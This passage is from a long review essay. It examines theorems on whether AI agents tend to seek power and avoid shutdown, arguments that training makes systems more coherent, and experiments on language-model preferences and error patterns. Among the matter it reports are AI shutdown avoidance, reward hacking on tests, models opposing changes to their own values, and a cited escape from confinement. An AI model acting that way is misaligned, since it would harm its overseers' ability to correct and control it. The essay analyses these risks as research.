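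The theorem takes any reward function and covers every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, so it doesn't assume uniformly random rewards. For example, there are 24 ways to distribute rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 among the four end states. The 10 lies behind "on" in 18 of them and behind "off" in the other 6.

In general, suppose that actions a and b lead to parts of the environment that the agent can't reach by doing anything else. The agent's options in each part are the patterns of visits it could make to the various states. The symmetry condition holds if swapping some pairs of states turns every option after b into an option after a, so that the options after a "contain a copy" of the options after b. Then, for any reward function and any discount factor, at least as many shuffles of the rewards make a optimal as make b optimal, because whenever b is strictly better, swapping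 the rewards of the paired states makes a strictly better. When a is strictly better, the same swap may not make b strictly better, because a may also offer options that have no counterpart after b.

This condition is hard to meet exactly. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another version for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the state or cycle of states in which it ends up. When there are several possibilities, most shuffles make it best not to end up in any given one. The agent can never leave shutdown, so most shuffles make it best to avoid entering it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who turns left into a ghost gets one ending, while the other directions keep thousands of endings open.

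The theorem doesn't show that an agent will avoid every state with little power, or always take the route with the most. For example, a robot may pause in the middle of a room on its way elsewhere, and the authors describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They also assume finitely many states, an agent that sees the whole state, and optimal behavior. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

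*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an earlier model centered on resources, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proposed in 2015. They imagined a universe divided into regions, and an agent that adds up a utility for each region and can move resources between them. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, it prefers to drain that region's resources whenever it can use them better elsewhere. This result depends on the indifference, because an agent that gave every region a high utility for remaining undisturbed would have a reason to leave them alone.

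### Agents that don't maximize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that building something other than a maximizer may not prevent power-seeking. Suppose Pac-Man can run into a ghost, or avoid it and reach a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

A maximizer survives in four of the six arrangements, since the ghost has the highest utility in only two. A minimizer, which always picks the outcome with the lowest utility, also survives in four. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. If good enough means a utility of at least 3, it always survives in the two arrangements where the ghost is worth 0 and survives half the time in the other four. An agent that picks entirely at random survives two times in three, whatever the utilities are.

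These procedures tend to favor survival because changing their settings can redirect them from the ghost to the fruit. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings make it favor the first set, some fixed rearrangement of those settings would make it favor the second. If each such setting has n suitable rearrangements, and all the resulting settings are different, then at least n times as many settings favor the second set as favor the first. For the maximizer, n is 2, because one can swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's.

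The settings don't have to be utilities. For example, an agent might run into the ghost if its dial is set to 1 and survive if it's set to anything from 2 to 6. An agent that runs into the ghost at every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

An agent's settings can reward individual actions or final results, and the difference matters as much here as it did for utility functions. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player begins on a ladder and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that every action except going down is fatal. Most settings that reward individual actions still favor something other than going down, because there are four alternatives, so the agent tends to die. Most settings that reward final results favor going down, because a living player can reach many more results. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargeting over actions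 less worrying than retargeting over results, but also less useful.

They also argue that better training methods are more retargetable. One early learning algorithm can't get out of the first room of the game, whatever the rewards are. A method that explores further can find a sword in another room. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values makes it leave. We want AI systems that can do many different tasks, and that flexibility is close to retargetability.

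In this argument, the training process is retargetable, but the system it produces may not be. After training, the system might have fixed habits that no one can easily redirect. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that a trained system need not have the reward as its goal. They speculate that different rewards would train different goals into a capable system, but this isn't part of the theorem.

### What do random goals favor?

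In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine the same question. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could be, and he assumes for the sake of argument that these desires are random. He counts Sia as biased toward an action if Sia has n available actions and the chance of choosing that one is greater than 1 in n.

Gallow finds that Sia is biased toward actions that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or resources. The 3/4 in the button example is an instance of the bias toward later choices. But if "on" led to only one end state, "on" and "off" would be equally likely to be best, even though the agent would survive in only one case. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler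 (2025) dispute the bias toward keeping present desires. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow also objects that many writers assume, without noticing, that anything useful to have is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and might fail. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve her mind or stockpile resources would delay the milk. One might reply that a superintelligence could get these things with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes that we know something about Sia's desires. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a related doubt about whether the existing accounts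 of what it means to promote a goal can support alarming conclusions.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to these criticisms with more general theorems. He measures an agent's power by the lotteries over final outcomes that it could bring about. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility, isn't indifferent between all outcomes, and whose utilities are assigned at random. Every outcome is equally likely to have a given utility, and no assignment of utilities is ruled out in advance.

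An agent with a randomly chosen utility function is more likely to choose a position that gives it every option another does, and more, than to choose the other. The result is stronger if the better position lets the agent take any lottery available in the weaker one and shift a little probability toward any outcome it likes. The agent is then almost certain to prefer the better position, and would accept some small loss or risk to get it. More money or computing power might have roughly this effect.

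Tarsney uses the first of these results to defend survival as a common goal. A living agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do, so the living agent's options include the dead one's. He acknowledges that this idealizes slightly, because it assumes that sitting idle and being dead lead to the same outcomes, which is false for an agent that cares whether it is alive.

He also proves that, with three or more outcomes, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes, and the agent can either rule out one and have a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or raise the chance of one to 1/2 and have a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

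- An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, and raising the chance of a good one gives it only 5/6.
- An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other three 0. Ruling out a bad outcome gives it 1/3, and raising the chance of the good one gives it 1/2.

So we can't say which position gives more power unless we know what kind of goals the agent is likely to have. Tarsney thinks real choices will often be like this, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. The exception is when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any expected utility maximizer would want that power, unless it had to give up a lot to get it or its prospects were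 already very good. If AI systems have many powerful rivals, we will learn much less from the theorems.

An agent can also gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. Tarsney describes a group of friends so deferential that any of them could get any pizza they asked for, so they all have absolute power over the choice of pizza. They would start competing if they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring to each other.

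A random agent might also dislike seeking power for its own sake. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about the agent's goals, we should think it equally likely to enjoy seeking power, so the overall tendency to seek power may remain. But the tendency would get weaker. In the button example, suppose we add a bonus or a penalty, with equal probability, for the act of choosing "on". If the amount is small, the chance that "on" is best stays near 3/4. As the amount grows, the chance falls toward 1/2, as in the last row of the table. For an agent that cares about both its actions and their results, the chance is somewhere between 1/2 and 3/4.

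### Which goals will real systems have?

The most serious objection is that counting the possible utility functions does not predict which ones training will produce. In the button example, 18 of the 24 arrangements favor "on". If training produced one of the other six 99 times in 100, the agent would nearly always choose "off", even though the theorem would still be true.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates this with his own values. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he gives these outcomes values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four outcomes, 18 give a crime the highest value. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that proportion but wouldn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. He thinks the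 same would be true of a capable system that had learned something about morality from reasonable training data.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They compare the shuffles to voters and point out that some may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies in his earlier paper that this difficulty must be argued for, and that the theorems leave out designers altogether.

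Thorstad also questions whether counting end states is meaningful. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. In the button example, five Dreamland states would reduce the chance that "on" is best from 3/4 to 3/8. If agents would prefer Dreamland, Thorstad says, the shutdown problem has an easy solution. But if they would see that the dreams are all much alike, the number of states on each side was never a good guide to what they would do.

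The second possibility is much more plausible, and it weakens the argument from counting but doesn't refute it. If an agent cares about the differences between the three "on" states but not about the differences between dreams, it still has more to choose from when it stays on. But the argument then depends on what the agent cares about, which the symmetry condition can't establish.

Thorstad separately objects that the theorems don't show that AI systems would want power enough to disempower humanity for it, which an argument for catastrophe has to show. Money is useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems compare options only by which one is best, so an agent that barely prefers staying on counts the same as one that would do anything to stay on. An agent that is better able to achieve its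 goals might also use that ability for good ends, such as saving the whales.

Thorstad cites language models as evidence that training can do better than chance. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do by itself during a long task, when nobody has pointed out the problem.

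Tarsney argues that if most possible goals give an agent reason to seek power, developers need strong evidence that a very capable system's goals are among the exceptions before they release it. He thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how hard it will be to give them good ones.

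In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar narrowed the possible goals to those that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers part of the objection, since training has already excluded many of the goals in the original count. But many goals can fit the same rewards, so the conclusion still depends on which of them the agent is likely to learn.

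## Do training and competition make AI systems more coherent?

Shah showed that a system can be coherent without pursuing any goal, but did not show how often this happens. Grace thinks it will be rare. She argues that real pressures push AI systems toward coherence, and that this usually makes them better at pursuing goals. Her argument is strongest for systems that already care about results. Experiments on language models support part of it, since larger models rank outcomes more consistently than smaller ones. But when models fail at long tasks, they often fail in a different way each time.

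### Three sources of pressure

Grace sees three ways in which the prospect of wasting money might make an AI system more coherent, though a theorem about such waste can't change the system by itself. The system may notice that its preferences conflict and revise them. Its designers, or a training process that selects for success, may favor more coherent versions. Coherent systems may also beat incoherent ones in competition. Grace works out only the first in any detail and expects the others to be similar.

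The trivial utility function doesn't remove this pressure, because the pressure depends on what a system actually prefers, not the preferences an observer could attribute to it. Grace imagines a creature called Alex that twitches on the ground. Some utility function rewards exactly those twitches, so Alex looks coherent from the outside. But suppose Alex has its own preferences and beliefs, and they don't favor twitching. If it can notice this and act on it, its behavior will change.

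Her more realistic example is a software assistant that deals with a gym for its owner. It offers to buy a membership for $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for limiting use to the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. The assistant may just like agreeing to things, in which case it has done nothing inconsistent. But if it wants its owner to have both a good membership and money, and it weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

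This assumes that a system has preferences apart from its behavior. Grace defends the assumption with an example of two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy just to sit together, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees where to go.

Grace gives two reasons why becoming more coherent should make a system pursue goals, even though twitching can be coherent too. The first is that the more coherent agent will probably resemble its old self. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades or something unrelated to balls. The second is that an agent that sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it achieves less than one that consistently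 does one or the other. A company that rotates through three chief executives with different priorities wastes much of its effort, even if none of them tries to thwart the others. So an agent that becomes more coherent will typically want roughly what it wanted before and get more of it.

Grace offers these as plausible guesses. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years of it haven't stopped people from choosing inconsistently in the Allais paradox. An agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays is consistent, so it faces no internal pressure to change, but its owner may still want to change it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. AI Impacts concludes only that systems that are already at least slightly goal-directed face some pressure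 toward coherence, and arguably toward goal-directedness.

The first kind of pressure may also fail to make an agent coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It then seems to value $1 and $2 equally, so losing a dollar doesn't make it worse off by its own standards. It could remove the contradiction by dropping one of the two prices, but its preferences give it no reason to drop either, or to choose one over the other. Grace grants that an incoherent creature may have no reason of its own to reform, but assumes that such creatures often want to anyway, as people seem to. Pressure from designers and competitors doesn't depend on this assumption. A company that sells the agent's services will notice the lost dollar even if the agent doesn't care about it, so selection from outside is the more dependable of her routes.

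### What does training reward?

Yudkowsky defended the selection argument in a comment on Shah's essay. He wrote that almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will give low grades to strategies that run in circles. Natural selection also works against such strategies in animals, which is why most animals behave as if they ranked their desires. An AI could in principle have an overwhelming preference for a history full of circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference. He cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argued that systems with arbitrary preferences about every small decision would have been too incoherent to hack their way out of confinement.

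Another commenter replied that the argument needs two premises: that the AI cares mainly about outcomes, and that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resist shutdown. Shah argued that the second premise isn't enough. The commenter accepted that training may well make the first premise true, especially since developers now train models heavily on results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. But that is a prediction about what developers will do, and no coherence theorem implies it.

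A third participant objected that "coherence arguments" is the best name anyone has for a wide family of reasoning, which includes Yudkowsky's point about training. The name matters less than the premise, which training doesn't always satisfy. A coding agent rewarded only when the tests pass has good reason to take the shortest path to passing them. If graders also score the steps along the way, or score a single reply before seeing its results, training can favor habits that don't improve the final result. The theorem about final states lost its force for the same reason, because separate steps could be rewarded.

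The same thread gives an example where the premise doesn't hold. High-school students trade play stocks, but none of them cares about finishing with lots of play money. They want the prices to display funny numbers, such as 69 or 666. The market will be full of easy profits that nobody bothers to take, and this violates no theorem. Someone answered that the students who chase funny numbers will soon run out of money, leaving the trading to those who follow coherent strategies.

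That answer is right if some students in the class care about money and others don't. Students who don't care about money still need it to move prices, so those who do care will gradually take control of the market. But in the original example, no one cares about money. Competition favors coherence about money only once some competitors want money or a teacher removes players who go broke. Likewise, the pressure on AI systems to be coherent depends on who is selecting them and for what.

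Even people who largely share Yudkowsky's worries disagree about this premise. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why alignment is technically hard, lists "consequentialist preferences" among three apparent reasons its author is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

DragonGod (2023) raises a broader challenge in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, doubting that deep learning will produce strongly coherent systems. Such a system has final goals that never change and always picks the action with the highest expected value under one fixed utility function over states. Humans and other animals aren't like this. DragonGod favors the view that training strengthens many separate influences on decisions, each active in particular situations, and asks for experiments showing that systems become more coherent as developers train them for longer or make them larger.

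One reply to DragonGod held that both sides could be partly right. The separate influences on an agent's behavior may come to interfere with each other less, and the agent may fix the contradictions it notices among things it cares about. But the reply argued that the agent still wouldn't make itself maximize one overall function, because that would be a bad change by its present preferences. DragonGod similarly asked whether readers would take a pill that made them maximize a single simple utility function. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can decline the pill and still build a separate machine that maximizes such a function. People who are not strongly coherent might build one.

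### Do larger language models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran roughly the sort of experiment DragonGod wanted. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed these in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models of widely varying size, and asked each model to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which state of the world it would prefer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

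They then looked for numbers that would account for these frequencies. In their statistical model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of an outcome isn't fixed. It varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If x has a mean one unit higher than y, and each has a variance of one half, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible. Asking about all 124,750 pairs would be expensive, so the procedure concentrates on pairs that look close and on outcomes that have appeared in few comparisons.

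Several measures improved with scale:

- Larger models were more decisive, and gave the same answer more reliably when the wording changed.
- Their choices ran in circles less often. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. If a model answered by tossing a coin, 25% would.
- The fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.
- The utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, came closer to the average utility of its possible results.

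The researchers also tested whether models value means for the sake of ends. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In such a scenario, the first starting state might lead to the good final state with probability 70% and the second with 20%. If the good final state is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 7 and 2. The utilities of larger models fitted this pattern better. The fit became much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

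The fitted utility function is much more informative than a trivial one, because Mazeika and colleagues chose the list of outcomes in advance and used the fitted numbers to predict choices. A thousand numbers, a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes, summarize answers to more than a hundred thousand possible questions. No such summary would fit a model whose answers had no overall order. So larger models do, in a real sense, have more coherent preferences among these outcomes.

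The fit doesn't show that their preferences are complete. The study treats decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent with complete preferences may be indifferent between many things, and a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from a gap in its preferences. As in Thornley's example of the musician and the accountant, a model would reveal a gap if it showed no preference between x and y, even after a slight improvement to x, but always preferred the improved x to the original.

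Thurstone's model can reproduce this pattern. In one example, x has a mean of 0 and the improved x has a mean of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, while y has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 3. The formula then predicts that the agent will choose the improved x over x more than 99.9% of the time, x over y about 47% of the time, and the improved x over y about 53% of the time. Someone who can't compare the jobs would behave in almost the same way. A single fixed utility for each option couldn't produce this pattern, which depends on the bell curves having different widths.

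Pooling answers from both orders of presentation also hides the effect of order. A model that always picks the first option will choose each option in a pair half the time, so the procedure will record it as indifferent between all of them. A model that always picks x when x comes first, and picks it 40% of the time when it comes second, will appear to prefer x with probability 70%. That may be a good average, but it doesn't describe the model's behavior in either order. Mazeika and colleagues varied many other features of the questions, including the language, spelling, option labels and phrasing, and also put the questions in the middle of long software tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same across these changes.

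Another limit is that the models only stated preferences, without receiving what they chose or giving anything up for it. The study comes closest to testing decisions with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but the utilities still don't explain many of the answers. Even these answers only describe what the model would do, so the study doesn't test whether a model keeps working toward a preferred outcome when something gets in the way.

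The study's fitted utility functions imply that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it values its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers calculated these rates by fitting a curve for each good on which utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity, so that going from 1 life to 10 is worth as much as going from 10 to 100. The curves fit the model's answers closely, but it would be odd to treat them as its considered view of what lives are worth. The model may deny valuing one nationality above another when asked directly. One could take such a denial as evidence of a hidden preference, or as evidence that the model's answers about lives depend on how one asks.

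Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion, though some capable models were exceptions. Models of all sizes were moderately favorable to other kinds of power. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values, but the researchers say this doesn't mean that present models resist such changes in practice.

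Pressure of the kind Grace describes may also not have produced this coherence. Nobody in the experiment took money from an incoherent model or replaced it with a better one. The researchers found that the utilities of different large models grow more alike, and they suspect this is because the models' training text overlaps. The people who wrote that text mostly agree that falling poverty is better than an asteroid strike. A model that learns to reproduce their common ranking will have few cycles, even if training never punished it for waste. Cycles are most likely among outcomes that are hard to compare, and triples drawn at random will often include an easy comparison. The study is therefore good evidence that coherence on such questions grows with scale, but it provides only weak evidence about the cause.

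### Does predicting the next word guarantee incoherence?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models can't become fully coherent, however large they grow, because of how they produce answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system then outputs either the most likely word or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. Goldstein claims that choosing an answer because it is likely to come next differs in structure from choosing an action because of its expected value.

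He assumes that an ideal model's word probabilities would respect meaning, so that "yes" to one question is as likely as "no" to its negation. Suppose two events, A and B, can't both happen, and such a model gives weight to three views about how likely each one is.

| View | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
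| Third | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

When asked about A alone, the model answers 30%, because that answer has the most weight. When asked about B, it answers 40%. Under two of the views, the chance of "A or B" is 30%, and together they outweigh the first view, so the model answers 30% to that question too. Suppose the model then bets at these prices on tickets that pay $100. It buys a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $30, so it has spent $40 more than it received. It must pay out anything it wins on A or B to the holder of the ticket it sold, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts would average the three views, as in the last row, and their chances for A and B would add up to their chance for "A or B".

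Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Goldstein supposes that a model gives a weight of 40% to the ranking A > B > C, and 20% each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. Rankings that put A above B have a total weight of 60%, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always gives the most likely answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and a trader could use it as a money pump. Bales's company board example has the same paradox, with directors instead of rankings.

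The example shows that a next-word predictor can have circular preferences. Goldstein makes the stronger claim that the architecture guarantees them, but this doesn't follow. If one ranking has more than half the weight, the most likely answer to every question agrees with it, so there is no cycle. There is also no cycle if the options lie on a scale and no ranking with any weight puts the middle option last. Dividing the weight at random among the six possible rankings, with every division equally likely, produces a cycle only one time in 16.

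Goldstein replies to the first point by arguing that training on text makes models spread their probability widely, since that is the most accurate way to predict what people will write. This is plausible for a model trained only to predict text, but developers also train models with reinforcement learning, which can concentrate nearly all the probability on one answer. He sets such training aside as irrelevant to the argument, but it affects the uncertainty his examples depend on. A model that writes out its reasoning can also list the three views and average them, after which "21%" may well be the most likely next output.

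The experiments of Mazeika and colleagues are a rough test of his claim about preferences, because the questions were asked separately, as his argument requires. A model that drew its answers at random from the weights in his example would produce a cycle 28% of the time. The largest models produced cycles in under 1% of triples. But 500 outcomes form more than 20 million triples, so a rate just under 1% would still leave around 200,000 cycles for a trader to look for.

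Randomness in a model's answers also makes it easier to exploit. If a model accepts a bad trade one time in a hundred, a trader who can start a new conversation after each refusal will need about a hundred attempts on average to get the trade accepted. Asking the model many times and acting on its most common answer would mostly prevent this. It wouldn't remove the kind of cycle in Goldstein's example, where the majority answers favor A over B, B over C, and C over A.

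Goldstein accepts that his results may not hold within a single conversation, where a model can see its earlier answers and keep to them. He suggests that we might then ascribe agency to the model over the course of that conversation and not to the underlying network. This is a large concession, since an AI agent working on a long task normally keeps a record of what it has done. He also proposes using money pumps to take resources from dangerous AI systems, but this would work only on a system that forgets its earlier trades or that trades with strangers without checking them.

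### Do models fail consistently?

Instead of asking about preferences, one can look at mistakes. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It depends on whether repeated attempts go wrong in the same way, not on preferences, so it differs from incoherence in decision theory.

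Their measure for programming tasks splits a model's error into squared bias and variance. Each task comes with automatic tests, and a solution scores 1 for each test it passes and 0 for each it fails. Suppose a model passes a test on 70% of its attempts. Its average squared distance from a perfect score is 0.3. Its average score of 0.7 is 0.3 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.09, and the remaining 0.21 is variance.

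| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |

For a single test, the share of error that comes from variance always equals the pass rate. A model that improves from 10% to 95% therefore becomes much more "incoherent" by this measure, even though it has become far more reliable. A high share means that the remaining failures are occasional lapses, not that the model behaves chaotically overall.

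Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that led models to reason for longer or take more actions. Because such questions tend to be harder, the researchers separated length from difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half. The two halves had about the same average score, so the link between pass rate and variance can't easily explain the difference.

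The researchers tested the effect of model size by giving general knowledge questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Larger models did better on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. On the hardest questions, increasing model size reduced both bias and variance, but it reduced bias faster.

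They found the same in an artificial setting, where they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so most of the remaining error was variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably over many steps.

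Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They also argue that a language model producing text or taking actions is a system that moves from state to state, and that only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems optimize any given function. Thorstad's objection to counting utility functions applies here too, because developers don't pick systems at random, and training selects quite strongly for systems that get results.

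The measurements alone also can't settle the question about goals. A model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias although no goal is involved. A system may also have a stable goal but produce very inconsistent results because it usually fails, like a clumsy thief who gets caught in a different way each time. Bias is undefined without a known correct answer, so all the tasks with a bias score had one. Those tasks would not reveal a hidden goal that showed up only when a system had real power. For open questions about safety, the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time.

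Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also slightly lowered variance's share of the error, except in Sonnet 4. The researchers point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't take back its actions. But an agent can compare several plans before acting, or check a program before running it. Developers have good commercial reasons to build in such corrections, which is the kind of pressure from designers that Grace had in mind.

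These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank kayaks and carbon taxes consistently in one-letter answers and still act incoherently in a task with hundreds of steps. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so neither shows how large this gap is in the strongest models of late 2026.

Even if training and competition do make AI systems more coherent, the result may not be safe. Hägele and colleagues split bias, or systematic error, into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its designers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, where the designers wanted correct answers and training rewarded them. But they worry that when the reward is badly chosen, better models would shrink the variance, or random error, and the first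 gap toward zero and leave the second unchanged. Such a model would reliably do what was rewarded, even where its designers wanted something else.

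## Can goal-directedness be measured from behavior?

A trivial utility function fits any behavior, so finding one that fits a system's behavior doesn't show whether the system is working toward a goal, or which one. Researchers have tried two ways of excluding trivial functions. One is to penalize complicated utility functions, because a trivial one usually has to spell out what the agent does in every situation. The other is to let utility depend on the world around the agent but not on the agent's own actions. Both give sensible answers in small experiments, but the answers depend on choices that we can't make from behavior alone, such as which outcomes to consider and what kinds of mistakes to expect from an agent.

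### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in crediting a system with beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict it. In this approach, which he called the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. In the physical stance, we instead predict its behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. We can take either stance toward anything, so the choice depends on which predicts better for the effort involved.

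*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. The first is a falling stone. Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing computer, which the paper illustrates with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and informative about its moves. So the intentional stance can suit a system that only reacts to its current situation.

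### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues used probability to choose between stances. In their small grid world, a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four colored balloons. An observer watches its path and considers two hypotheses, and assigns each a starting probability of one half.

If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these, and so 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. If the triangle is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons. It makes a best move toward that balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The observer doesn't know the rule, the balloon or the value of ε, and so averages over the possibilities. Bayes's rule then gives

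P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device)).

The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis gave to the path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for agent |
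| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 100,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for device |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a rule that looks only at the next square is unlikely to lead an agent to it.

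On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns toward a different one. If the observer assumes that agents never change their goals, the device hypothesis scores 64.5 and the agent hypothesis 92.1, so the triangle looks like a device. If the observer assumes that agents may occasionally change their goals, the agent hypothesis scores 30.3, well below 64.5, so the triangle looks like an agent. The triangle makes the same moves in both cases, so the conclusion depends on what the observer assumes about agents.

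### Simple in which language?

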